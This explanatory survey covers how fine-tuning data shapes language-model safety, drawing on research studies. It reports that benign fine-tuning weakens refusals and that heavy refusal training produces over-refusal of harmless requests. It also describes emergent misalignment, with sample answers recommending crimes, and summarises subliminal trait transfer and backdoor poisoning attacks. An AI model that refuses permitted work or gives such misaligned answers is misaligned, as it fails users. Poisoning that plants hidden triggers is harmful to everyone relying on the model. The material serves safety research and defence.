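Fine-tuning on harmless examples can even undo a model's earlier safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two finished chat models on Alpaca and on Dolly, another collection of ordinary requests with replies. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's rules prohibit. GPT-4 graded the replies, and the table shows how many received the worst grade.

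| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or practice at being helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. Larger changes per training step and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse. Maini and colleagues later found a similar loss after training on school mathematics, which has even less to do with safety.

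An obvious remedy is to include refusals in the new data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that making safety examples a tenth of the mixture was enough to retain a model's safety. The larger share may explain the difference, because 1,000 examples are about 2% of the full Alpaca collection. The choice of examples may also have helped, since *GR-SAP* takes half of them from difficult cases when enough are available, while random sampling would mostly pick easy ones.

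### Too many refusals

Adding too many refusals makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues mixed harmful requests and safe refusals into ordinary instruction data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a mixture with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. But Bianchi and colleagues found that larger amounts led to over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) confirms this on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal over-refusal. As the number of safety examples grew, the gains in safety shrank and over-refusal rose noticeably.

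*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports figures for two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. One was trained only on harmful prompts, and the other was also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. The ranges in the figures cover two ways of choosing the harmful prompts.

| Result | Harmful prompts only | With harmless prompts added |
|---|---|---|
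| Ordinary harmless requests refused | 32–36% | 14–17% |
| Harmless requests that look like attacks refused | 74–84% | 30–51% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 2.1–3.1% | 5.1–7.9% |

Suppose the model receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them attacks and the rest harmless. Training on the mixed data would let three to five more attacks succeed, but the model would also answer about 1,800 more of the harmless requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the attacks could achieve.

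The balance within the fine-tuning set therefore matters, even though the set's share of all training text is a poor guide to its effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers upset this balance by accident. They increased the harmful prompts from which they generated refusals from 50 to 465 but kept the same amount of general data, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of this, but the model still refused some questions about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of such help. They made these comparisons with only 34 harmless prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

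The quality of the examples matters as well as their balance. In tests for *DataRx* (2026), a small number of safe examples from one collection, Aegis, greatly reduced successful attacks, though adding more sometimes increased them again. With another collection, BeaverTails, the model became less safe as the share of supposedly safe examples grew, perhaps because many of those examples were of poor quality.

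### Emergent misalignment

As expected, the unsafe examples in *DATE-LM* made models worse at handling similar requests. More surprisingly, *Emergent misalignment* found that fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow kind made it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the rates: 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

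Betley and colleagues then trained another model on the same kind of insecure code, but this time the user asked for it for a security course. The broad misconduct largely disappeared. The code was nearly the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned from what the reply implied about the assistant's intentions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any of these subjects caused misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, for example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars first suggested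 robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for someone checking a dataset by hand to notice.

Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. They warn that these are not safe limits, since someone who chooses examples deliberately can change a model with far fewer. In this case the damage was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

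### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

Some researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice favours a character who would give it, because this lowers the loss. That character also has other habits, which appear when users ask about something else.

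A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the assistant is either a careful adviser, who gives wrong advice 1% of the time, or a malicious one, who gives it 90% of the time. The model starts with a probability of 1% for the malicious adviser. The malicious adviser is 90 times as likely to give a wrong reply, so one wrong reply raises that probability to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. The careful adviser is 9.9 times as likely to give a correct reply, so each correct reply lowers the probability. Over many examples, the malicious adviser becomes the more probable explanation if more than about a third of the replies are wrong.

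The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation. But the idea would explain why good examples can reverse the effect so quickly. It would also explain the security course result, because the course gives a well-meaning assistant a reason to write insecure code.

Other researchers have found signs that such characters exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the model after post-training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues partly predicted a fine-tuned model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning.

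Nadaf tested the explanation more directly in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model processed the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in the model's activity to find a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect.

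This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method did not separate the two. Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast with the security course. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. Implied intent may therefore matter less in smaller models than in GPT-4o.

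If these characters come from pretraining, further training on stories about villains might be enough to bring one out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. Many concerned villains, domination or abuse. They then fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 of these texts, each cleaned up and presented as the answer to a matching prompt. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and in that case another 32% were incoherent. When they instead trained the models on new requests and replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the documents, the highest rate was 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent.

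The subject of the conversations still mattered, because those based on random web documents caused less misalignment. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already has to the role of assistant, and that replies written in an assistant's style do this efficiently. They could not tell whether the form of the exchange or some property of model-written text was responsible. Either way, the result suggests that a villain's speech in a novel is less dangerous in a corpus than an assistant's reply expressing the same attitude.

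### How much models differ

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score measures how much of the possible increase in misconduct took place:

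score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives people in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, it scores 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80. Averaged over all the tests, Ministral 3 14B scored 0.565, Llama 3.3 70B 0.306, Qwen3 32B 0.197, Gemma 4 31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8 27B 0.001. Models trained on good replies to the same prompts scored near zero, so the bad replies caused most of the change.

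Model size did not predict the result. The two newest models scored lowest, but it is too early to conclude that newer models are immune. The fine-tuning method adjusted only part of Qwen3.8's unusual design, which may explain its score. Ministral's high score may partly reflect damage to its general ability, which fell by nearly seven points. The team also trained each combination only once.

A developer who tests a model with only a few questions can miss the problem. Across the eight models, those trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

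### Predicting the effect of a conversation

Reading the data can catch some harmful examples. Anyone would object to the reply about the Rwandan genocide, and a programmer could find insecure code. But most of Alpaca looks harmless, and training on it still weakened two models' safety. Methods for tracing harmful behaviour back to its training examples can also fail. When Jiao and colleagues added refusals of toxic requests to the harmless data, these methods became much less accurate because the refusals looked like the unsafe examples. A developer who relied on such a method to filter data might delete the conversations that teach a model to refuse.

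A different approach is to judge each conversation by what it would do to the model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues do this by measuring traits inside the model. They start with a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and have the model generate replies that show it and replies that do not. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the *persona vector* is the difference between the average activity for the two groups:

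v = mean activations (replies with the trait) − mean activations (replies without it)

To score a training conversation, Chen and colleagues compare its reply with the one the model would have given by itself:

score = (activations for the training reply − activations for the model's own reply) · v / |v|

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and the vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). If the training reply is at (3, 4) and the model's own reply is at (2, 1), they lie 5 and 2 units along the vector. The score is the difference, 3. A positive score predicts that training will strengthen the trait. A reply much like the model's own would score near zero, since it gives the model little to learn.

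Unlike most filters, this method can take context into account when scoring "I agree". The activations for those words depend on the message before them, so the score could be high after A's accusation and near zero after "It looks like rain." That difference would depend on whether the vector captures sycophancy and on how the model would have answered A.

Generating the model's own reply to every prompt takes a lot of compute. *DataShield* (2026) instead uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to measure the model's tendency to comply with requests. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 harmless examples with the highest scores made two chat models much easier to attack, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores preserved their safety. Some harmless conversations are much riskier to train on than others, and a developer may be able to find them before training.

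*From Data to Behavior* (2026) goes further and simulates training on a whole dataset. It summarises the activations the dataset typically produces in a model not yet trained on it, adds that summary to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and checks for unwanted behaviour.

The benefit is smaller on ordinary data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that predicts which examples will cause misalignment. On UltraChat, it limited misalignment in multiple-choice tests better than an ordinary classifier for three of four models, and equally well for the fourth. But in conversational tests, it reduced worrying behaviour only in the longest ones, which had 30 turns.

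A developer can also look for changes inside the model after training. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the answers were bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests. These methods mostly detect traits people think to look for, so they could miss an unexpected one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and such text can carry a trait that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning* in their 2025 paper of that name. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers. A "student"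 model, which is not given the instruction about cats, then trains on the remaining answers. In some cases, it names the cat as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher's numbers picked up the teacher's preferences when both had started as the same model, but not when the two had been trained independently. Their mathematical explanation is that a student with the same starting parameters moves towards the teacher when it learns to imitate the teacher's output, whatever the output is about. Learning to produce the teacher's numbers can therefore also bring the student closer to the teacher's preferences.

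Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. When they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model frozen, the effect depended on how many parameters they added. It vanished when they adjusted all the model's parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions. One student trained with Qwen's usual instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given them again, but in only 12.9% without them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share their starting parameters, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments.

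Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) dispute that subliminal learning requires LoRA or shared starting parameters. They trained many small students on numbers generated by a teacher with a favourite animal, and trained control students on numbers from a model without that preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much these students typically exceeded their own controls.

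| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is usually much weaker. Tang and colleagues also produced it while adjusting all the parameters. In some models, how often the teacher chose each number explained much of the result. New lists with the same frequencies but no meaningful order produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the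 student's general language ability suffered.

Another result may matter more for current chatbots. In a common form of post-training, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. This method passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. The researchers had removed mentions of bears from the text, but the student was still trained on the teacher's probabilities for animal words.

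These tests show that a developer can't tell whether model-written data is safe just by reading it. The developer also needs to know which model wrote the data and to test that model's behaviour. The tests all concern preferences such as favourite animals, trees and colours, so they don't show how easily a harmful disposition would spread in the same way.

### Poisoned documents

Someone may also plant bad examples, for instance by publishing web pages that a crawler will collect. This is called *data poisoning*. One possible aim is a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt.

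In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that an attack needed roughly the same number of documents at every size. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. If the same number of documents works in both the smallest and the largest corpus, its share of the largest is about 43 times smaller.

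Adding clean text therefore does not dilute this kind of attack as much as one might expect. A filter that removes 99% of planted documents may still leave enough for the attack to work if the attacker planted many more than necessary. Reading the documents may not help either. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which Tang and colleagues cite, Draganov and colleagues passed preferences from one family of models to another through ordinary prose, even after filtering it.
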